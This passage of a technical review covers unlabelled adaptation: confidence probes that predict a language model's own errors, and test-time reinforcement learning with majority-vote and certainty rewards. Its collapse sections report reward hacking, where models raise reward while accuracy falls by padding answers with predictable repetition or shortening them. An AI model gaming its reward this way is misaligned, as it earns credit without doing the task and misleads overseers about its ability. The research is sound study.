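A change in class frequencies can make this method move the boundary in the wrong direction. Suppose the average of the new inputs is 1. If all inputs have shifted by 1, the boundary should move to 1. But if the classes have stayed in place and 75% of inputs now belong to the upper class, the average is also 1, and the best boundary is about −0.27. Moving it to 1 would then make the classifier worse.

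We can tell the two explanations apart here because the first gives equal peaks at −1 and 3, and the second gives unequal peaks at −2 and 2. The average alone doesn't show this difference. Jhawar and Wang found something similar on CIFAR-100-C, where reordering the same pictures could change which adaptation method was best. Only a summary that keeps the order can detect this, and not in every case.

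Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, state directly what an update without labels needs. Let ψ be the loss that the method minimizes, such as entropy, and ℓ the true loss, which requires labels. They assume that, for weights close to the original ones,

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

The left side is positive when both losses fall in roughly the same direction. The constant α measures how well they agree, and ζ allows for some mismatch. With α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02, a small enough step is guaranteed to reduce the true loss only while ‖∇ℓ‖² is greater than 0.04. As the model approaches the best nearby weights, the gradient of the true loss shrinks below this threshold and the guarantee no longer applies, although entropy can keep falling.

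From this and other assumptions, Zhou and colleagues derive limits on how quickly a model can recover after a shift. They measure recovery against the nearby model with the lowest ψ, not the most accurate one, so a model can recover fully by this measure and still give many wrong answers. They also show that a batch of related inputs, such as successive video frames, is equivalent to a smaller batch of independent ones. If the dependence between inputs falls to a quarter of its previous value with each step, their formula reduces a batch of 64 to an effective size of about 13.

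### Which assumptions unlabelled data can check

Wei and colleagues also analyse learning without pseudo-labels. Under expansion and separation, a classifier can find the true classes almost perfectly, but only as unnamed groups. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names, and nothing in the inputs shows which is correct. The starting model has to supply the names, so it must be right often enough in each group. In the roads example, a perfect gap between two groups of pictures would exist in both worlds, so excluding world B requires the assumption that most of the starting answers are right.

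| Assumption | What unlabelled inputs can show | What requires labels or outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Low-density separation | Whether there is a gap, and whether the boundary runs through it | Whether the gap separates the classes |
| Expansion | To some extent, how closely the inputs are connected | Whether connected inputs share a class, and how many pseudo-labels are wrong |
| Gradual shift | How much the inputs as a whole change between batches | How far each class has moved |
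| Aligned gradients | Which way the entropy falls | Which way the true loss falls |

Even the condition on the inputs can be hard to check. Expansion is a property of all the pictures that could occur, and the pictures in any real sample are too far apart to be neighbours in Wei and colleagues' sense. They looked for evidence of expansion in pictures from an image generator, which could produce as many intermediate pictures as they needed.

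Gradual self-training has a practical advantage over the expansion theorem because its guarantee starts from the model's loss on source data, which the maker can measure with labels before release. The expansion theorem starts from the share of wrong pseudo-labels on the target data. Nobody can measure that share without labels, and an estimate based on the model's confidence may be badly wrong.

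## What language models know about whether they are right

If a model could pick out its own correct answers, it could use them as pseudo-labels. One way to try this is to collect questions with known answers, record which ones the model gets right, and train it to predict which ones it will get right. This training needs labels just once, but it helps with unlabelled data only if the predictions stay accurate on questions unlike those used in training.

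### The first attempts

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

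The other was to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, through an extra output, what share were right. The table gives the largest model's AUROC for separating questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python |
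|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada (the missing last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained on trivia questions to predict whether it would answer correctly also predicted this well on arithmetic, but poorly on the other tasks. It gave every Lambada question a low chance of being answered correctly, so its calibration there was very bad. Larger models did better on new tasks, and so did models trained on more varied questions. AUROC on GSM8K, which was in neither training set, rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when the training covered four tasks instead of one.

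Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that training on 1,000 graded answers was enough to predict whether a model's answers were right better than methods that rely on prompting or repeated sampling. For open-ended questions, training a small classifier on the model's existing activations wasn't enough, and they also had to let the training change those activations. Capable models could also learn to judge other models' answers without access to those models' internals, which suggests that the skill depends less on self-knowledge than one might think.

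### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at what this kind of training teaches a model. They took ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and gave them multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, so the probabilities of the option letters describe everything a model might answer. From these probabilities they computed two quantities for each question:

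accuracy = the probability of the correct option

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. Output consistency is 1 if a single option has all the probability and 0 if all the options are equally likely. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. Here are four invented cases with four options:

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Output consistency |
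|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the entropy is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so output consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 ≈ 0.88. The model picks the same wrong option nearly every time. If a model is usually right when it is consistent, the two quantities nearly match and one can substitute for the other, but they differ greatly on errors like this one.

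Yax and colleagues trained a copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy on a question without seeing an answer. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and a probe that reads a single number from the last layer. They tested the copies on whole topics left out of training. The science models, for example, were trained on subjects such as law and physics and tested on computer science, history and philosophy.

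Before training, each model stated its chance of being right as a percentage. On the held-out topics, these percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictions of a probe on the model's activations had a correlation of 0.73. An untrained probe couldn't serve as a baseline because it gives arbitrary numbers. Since the two figures come from different methods, some of the gain may come from reading the activations instead of asking for a percentage.

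Other tests of stated confidence disagree widely, too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families to give an answer and a confidence together, and got AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are uncertain because the test used only 100 trivia questions, and the models made just nine and eight errors. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four model families stated higher confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance. The studies used different models, questions and prompts, and the prompt alone has some effect. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8.

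### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

The trained predictions followed output consistency more closely than accuracy on medical questions, but followed accuracy more closely on arithmetic. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with true accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency. The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

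Yax and colleagues summarise this with the difference between the two correlations:

Δr = r(prediction, accuracy) − r(prediction, consistency)

Averaged over the ten models, Δr was −0.12 on held-out science and medicine topics and +0.27 on held-out arithmetic. They attribute the difference to the arithmetic test questions being much closer to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer numbers. None of the other medical topics is that similar to ophthalmology, which was also held out.

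To check this, they tested every trained model on held-out questions from all five datasets (science with four or ten options, arithmetic with four or ten, and medicine with four). Models trained on science did not follow accuracy on arithmetic, as they should have if arithmetic were simply easier to judge.

| Trained on | Tested on | Δr, probe at the last layer | Δr, probe at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
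| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The last column shows the results when Yax and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with the probe halfway through the network. They did this because the last layer sits just before the logits, and output consistency is easy to compute from logits, so a probe there might pick it up by accident. With the probe moved, the correlation with accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the predictions still followed output consistency. The predictions mostly stopped following accuracy on arithmetic, which suggests that this ability depends on the later layers.

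They also examined single questions. For each one, they measured its average distance to the 100 nearest training questions, using embeddings from a separate model, and compared two errors:

Δe = |accuracy − prediction| − |consistency − prediction|

Suppose a trained model predicts 0.80 for the question in the last row of the invented cases. Then Δe = 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71, so the prediction is much closer to consistency than to accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions and five training sets, Δe rose with distance (correlation 0.49). Distance thus accounts for about a quarter of the variation in these values, which are averages over all ten models and five training runs. With the middle probe, the correlation was only 0.07. Since that probe differs mainly in its results on arithmetic, much of the correlation with distance probably comes from the arithmetic questions.

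The order of learning also fits this account. On science and medicine, predictions began to track output consistency early in training, on both training and held-out topics. Later, they came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare the later stage to an outside observer who has watched the model answer many questions and remembers how well it did on each subject. Such a record requires labels and provides little information about a new subject.

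Output consistency is available for any question, but it has the weakness we would expect from the two-worlds argument. Yax and colleagues point out that some of the text a model learns from is wrong. An answer based on a falsehood in that text can be just as consistent as one based on a fact, and the model's activations need not differ between the two. On multiple-choice questions, anyone can also compute output consistency from the original model's probabilities without training anything, so the labels add very little where the trained predictions merely follow that consistency.

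Yax and colleagues tested fairly small models, with weights compressed to 4 bits, on factual multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning. They list these conditions as limitations, along with the small number of datasets and the use of a single embedding model to measure distance.

### Training on the spread of answers

An earlier experiment suggests it may be better to aim for consistency from the start. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. They then trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether this entropy was high, and another to predict whether the answer was right. Only the second probe needs correct answers for training.

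On tasks like those in training, the two were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. On new tasks, the entropy probe was better for every model tested. With short answers, its AUROC was higher by 0.08 to 0.11 for models from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For two 70-billion-parameter models that answered in full sentences, it was higher by 0.02 and 0.06.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn peculiarities of its training questions, because correctness depends on facts outside the model, whereas uncertainty is a property of the model itself. As one check, they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. A Llama-2 model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy probe's predictions also fell, although it was not trained on such passages. Neither probe was as good as sampling ten answers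 and measuring their entropy directly, which takes about ten times as much computation.

### Probes on new kinds of question

Some correctness probes do transfer, within limits. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple one. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer, and averaged them separately for questions it went on to answer rightly and wrongly. The difference between the averages is a direction w, and a new question with activations h gets the score

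score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They learned the direction from trivia questions and tested it on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The text classifier is an alternative that uses only an embedding of the question from a separate model, so it has no access to Llama's activations.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
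|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The probe transferred well to other factual questions, much better than the text classifier did, so the activations contain useful information that the wording of the question doesn't. On GSM8K the probe was no better than guessing, and the best of the six models reached only 0.601. This may be partly because success on a multi-step problem depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet when the probe reads the activations.

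This looks more encouraging than the results of Yax and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may also measure confidence. If it does, it should transfer between factual subjects and miss confident errors. They didn't compare the scores with output consistency, so this interpretation remains a guess. They also found that directions learned from narrow datasets, such as the one on medals, were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that those probes had learned cues specific to their own questions.

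Orgad and colleagues (2024) also found that probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but failed between tasks that need different ones (summarised in Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, *Correctness Is a Direction*, 2026). Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness rather than a universal one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that, in a model trained to reason at length, probes transferred well between GSM8K and a harder maths dataset, but not reliably from logic puzzles to maths.

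Transfer also varies from model to model, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model beat a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 points on others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse than that baseline on average.

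### How much of it is self-knowledge

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model, because some questions are hard for every model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) separated this shared difficulty from model-specific signals by training probes to predict one model's errors from another model's activations. For example, a probe might use Llama's activations to predict whether Qwen would be right. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

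On ordinary test sets, the other model's activations usually predicted whether a model was right about as well as the model's own did. But the two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so anything that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had a consistent advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for maths.

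Models seem to carry some information about their own factual knowledge that can't be obtained from other models, but this accounts for only a small part of correctness probes' success. Much of that success comes from general signs of how hard a question is.

The activations may also add little to what a model's output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to an error detector that already used signals from the output. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the AUROC rose by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. The detector was already close to perfect on this task, so it had little room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger, at 0.029 and 0.060.

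In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to pick the correct option from a model's activations were consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. The activations therefore contain information that the model doesn't use. But each dataset had its own probe, trained on the correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the model could find this information without labels.

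### Known and unknown entities

A model can plausibly detect whether a question concerns something it has learned about. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues searched small Gemma models for signals of this using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Ferrando's team found "knowledge-awareness" directions that influence whether the model refuses to answer.

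A model can recognise an entity and still get a fact about it wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) uses Barack Obama as an example. A model that has often seen his name near "Chicago" may answer correctly that he studied there, but the same association may lead it to answer wrongly that he was born there. If the model is asked where the obscure Brenda Johnston was born, it has nothing to recall and may answer "Portland".

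They sorted the answers of two models, LLaMA-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, according to how much they depended on the subject of the question:

1. Ask the model to complete a factual sentence, and record the probabilities of its next token.
2. Block the connections through which later parts of the network receive information about the subject, and measure how much the probabilities change.
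3. If a wrong answer changes them by more than the average for right answers, count it as built on a learned association. Otherwise, count it as unconnected to the subject.

Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA, 1,406 were built on an association. Inside the network, these errors looked much like correct recall, with the subject represented about as strongly as for right answers and the output entropy similarly low. For errors not built on an association, the representation was about 5% weaker in the middle layers and the entropy was higher. The weaker representation resembles the weaker features that Kang and colleagues measured when image classifiers received unfamiliar pictures.

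The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers in LLaMA, as AUROCs.

| Signal | Errors unconnected to the subject | Errors built on an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
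| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detect missing knowledge well but false associations poorly, and the answer's probability is useless for detecting false associations. Part of this contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they classed errors as false associations for depending on the subject as much as right answers do. But they didn't use any of the detectors to sort them, and the false associations are errors the model really makes.

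Errors built on an association are also more common for popular subjects, where users are most likely to encounter them. Among the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were errors built on an association and 94% were unconnected errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 14% and 34%. A feature that marks an entity as known would therefore be falsely reassuring in many cases.

Training the model to decline such questions didn't solve the problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions where its errors were unconnected to the subject, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions where it had a false association, slightly less than the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had answered correctly. Training it directly on questions with false associations raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

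Larger models may have the same problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it is sampled. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of a large model's errors, and all four types of detector tested had trouble finding them. Checking whether samples agree doesn't expose them either, so methods that reward a model for consistency can reward these errors too.

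## Language models that reward their own answers

A language model can answer the same question many times, and its most frequent answer is often better than a single attempt. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, can use that answer to train the model. A majority-vote reward goes to every sampled answer that matches the most frequent one, so the method doesn't need an answer key.

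### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the questions of a test, without the answers, and then scored them on the same questions. One round of their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question, each with written reasoning and a final answer.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
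3. Keep 32 of the responses. Give a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. Subtract the average reward of the group from each reward, and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Change the weights so that responses with a positive result become more probable and responses with a negative result less probable.
6. Repeat with the updated model, which holds a new vote.

Steps 4 and 5 come from GRPO, a common algorithm for training models to reason. If 12 of the 32 responses match the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each matching response gets +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. If all 32 match, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing more from that question.

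The table shows accuracy before and after training. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, AMC has 83, MATH-500 has 500 easier ones, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
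| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains are large in maths and small in science. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well when it rewarded its own answers as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on others. Other groups have since found similar gains. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that majority-vote training improved results by an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five benchmarks.

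Most rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong on most questions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its pseudo-labels were right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 7 twice and eight other numbers once each, and one of those eight is right. The vote picks 7. The other seven wrong answers correctly get no reward, so 70% of the rewards are correct, but only the two wrong 7s are rewarded. The 92% figure therefore makes the training signal look better than it is.

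### Rewards for certainty

A model can also be rewarded for being certain of what it writes, without any vote. These certainty-based rewards are the closest counterpart to entropy minimization in image classifiers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists five of them.

| Reward | How to compute it for one response |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution |
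| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token distributions |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of the tokens in the response |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens in the response |
| Probability disparity | Average gap between the two most probable tokens, over the tokens of the final answer |

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that majority voting did better than self-certainty on four maths benchmarks. Self-certainty raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 33.9% to 37.1%, and majority voting raised it to 41.9%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.1% with self-certainty and to 58.2% with majority voting. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to votes from responses with confident reasoning and makes other changes, added another 1.8 to 4.4 points depending on the model.

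### Sharpening

He and colleagues show that majority voting and the certainty rewards all have the same basic effect, called sharpening, which is to move probability towards answers the model already prefers. For majority voting, the derivation is short. Reinforcement learning often maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ current model)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model.

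1. The model that maximises this gives each response y the probability

   new p(y) = current p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

   where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

2. The reward is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Before the division by Z, the update therefore multiplies the first group by e^(1/β) and leaves the second unchanged.

3. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then Z = p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p, and

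   new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If each step reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. If the right answer is a different answer that starts with a share of 0.30, it falls to 0.18, then 0.08, then 0.03.

Real training takes one gradient step per vote and gets only part of the way to the optimum, so the change is slower. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and its share keeps rising.

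If every question sharpened separately, accuracy would end up equal to the share of questions on which the first majority vote was right. Trained models can do considerably better than this. He and colleagues took 1,024 answers per question from an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the majority was right on 50.8% of the questions. After training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores match the ones that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

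Shared weights could explain part of the excess, since training on one question can change later votes on others. Some of the excess probably also comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on the easiest problems alone, its accuracy on them rose to 71.2% and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The response limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have run out of space. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only to 39.2%.

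### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for longer on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote training led to scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 that matched or beat those from training with true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

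Changing the training settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. With 32 answers per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Sampling more answers makes the vote more reliable, but according to He and colleagues it also strengthens the push towards the majority answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even when they combined all the settings that had helped, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They didn't see this pattern when a model checked solutions to arithmetic puzzles instead of voting on them.

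The five rewards they tested failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy fell slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass.
- **Very short answers.** This happened with the probability reward, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.
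- **Repetition.** Both entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 have an average log probability of −0.36. Adding 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises the average to −0.04.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of its top answer without changing whether that answer was right. The top answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the two cases that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right even though the model's top answer was wrong at first.

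Training on wrong answers still improved the model's answers to other questions. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Each time, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them. In another test, they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

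The benefit could come through the shared weights, as in Press and colleagues' experiments with misclassified pictures. Language models could also improve by formatting their responses better or making them shorter, neither of which depends on the rewarded answer being right.

He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but reward hacking appeared with 512 or more. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems were the same in three repetitions. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also avoided collapse, which helps explain why test-time training on small benchmarks has looked successful.

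Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps of training on 32 problems, the model's outputs had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original model's, about half the figure for 512 problems. The training is stable in the sense that the model keeps its general ability, but its answers to the training problems may still be wrong.

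The starting model also affects how soon collapse occurs. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on a stronger model's reasoning did not collapse during the run. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also gained more from training with true answers. He et al. therefore propose using the time until collapse to estimate how much a model could gain from training with true answers, as a test that takes little compute and needs no labels. But they define collapse as the point when fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those from true answers, and checking this requires labels.

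### More votes do not correct a wrong majority

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons. The model may give a wrong answer more often than the right one, or it may prefer the right answer but produce an unlucky sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's true majority answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the true one. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is

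U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

When B is 0, U equals V, so all the error comes from sampling. When B is 1, U equals 1 − V, so an unlucky sample is the only way to get the right label. If ρ is the chance that a single answer is right, then for m votes

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

More votes make V smaller, which helps if the model usually gives the right answer and hurts if it doesn't. If ρ is 0.4, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time. The bound implies that a vote over 65 answers is wrong at least 73% of the time, and a vote over 257 answers at least 99%. The exact figure for 65 answers is about 95%.

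With more than two possible answers, the right answer may win the vote with only 40% of the samples, because the wrong answers can be spread over many alternatives. The same reasoning still applies if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. By the two-worlds argument, the model's samples alone can't show whether the most common answer is right.

Better voting methods mainly help when the vote is close. Mehrish and Vascon replace the count with a graph that also accounts for how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was. This raised the average gain from 20.4 to 21.7 points, and the improvement came where the answers disagreed enough to leave the outcome in doubt. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model rephrase each question and also pool votes across the wordings. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 31.7% before training, 54.0% after training with ordinary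 majority voting and 61.5% with the rephrased questions. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but if a false belief leads the model to the same wrong answer under every wording, that answer will still win the vote.

### Why many problems collapse together

Training fails with 512 problems but not with 128, and in the most extreme form of collapse, the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes both to the weights that problems share. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately doesn't explain either one.

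Ding's model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit for the + answer to problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only that problem, while v moves all the answers in the same direction. In a language model, v might stand for a preference for a certain number or format. The coupling λ measures how strongly v affects each problem. If the model samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority, the average push on a logit is

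F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the + answer. Like the push from entropy minimization, it always points towards the answer that is already more probable.

Suppose half the problems have a logit of 0.5 and half have −0.5. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, so they cancel and v doesn't move. Now suppose random sampling shifts every logit up by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4. The pushes become +0.067 and −0.047, so v moves further up, increasing the imbalance. For more confident problems, with logits of 2 and −2, the same shift produces pushes of +0.076 and −0.084, so v moves back. A small shift stops growing and starts shrinking once the logits are larger than about 1.32 in magnitude, where the more likely answer has a probability of 0.79.

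Whether the model collapses depends on which happens first. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, so the more problems there are, the longer they take to become confident. The shared parameter collects the signal from all the problems, so a shift in v grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger set therefore gives the shift more time to grow before the problems become confident enough to resist it. Collapse begins at roughly

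N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where a is the initial size of the logits, δ is the size of the random shift at the start, and F* = 0.096 is the push at a logit of 1.32. For a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.058 and ln[F*/F(a)] is about 0.51. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the critical number is 4.6 / (0.01 × 0.51), or about 900 problems.

In Ding's simulations with the same confidence and coupling, the transition came at about 536 problems. The formula gives the right order of magnitude but not an exact number, because it leaves out a constant and the simulations generate their own noise instead of using a chosen δ. In runs that collapsed, the model's reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Halving the coupling should make the critical number about four times larger, and the simulations came close to this. Models that started with logits above 1.32 never collapsed.

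Ding chose the coupling and didn't measure it in a language model, so these numbers can't be reliably compared with the threshold between 128 and 512 problems that He and colleagues found. The closest test used a small Transformer that decides whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version built to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a small network.

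The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding's predictions from measurements taken before training were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, though they did rank the riskier networks above the safer ones. One network started out so confident that the formula implied almost no risk, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A real network has many shared directions, and their strength can change during training.

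Ding also tried rewarding the Transformer for keeping the two answers equally common overall, much as some image methods keep predicted classes in balance. The Transformer no longer gave every input the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the task. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

### Random rewards and memorised benchmarks

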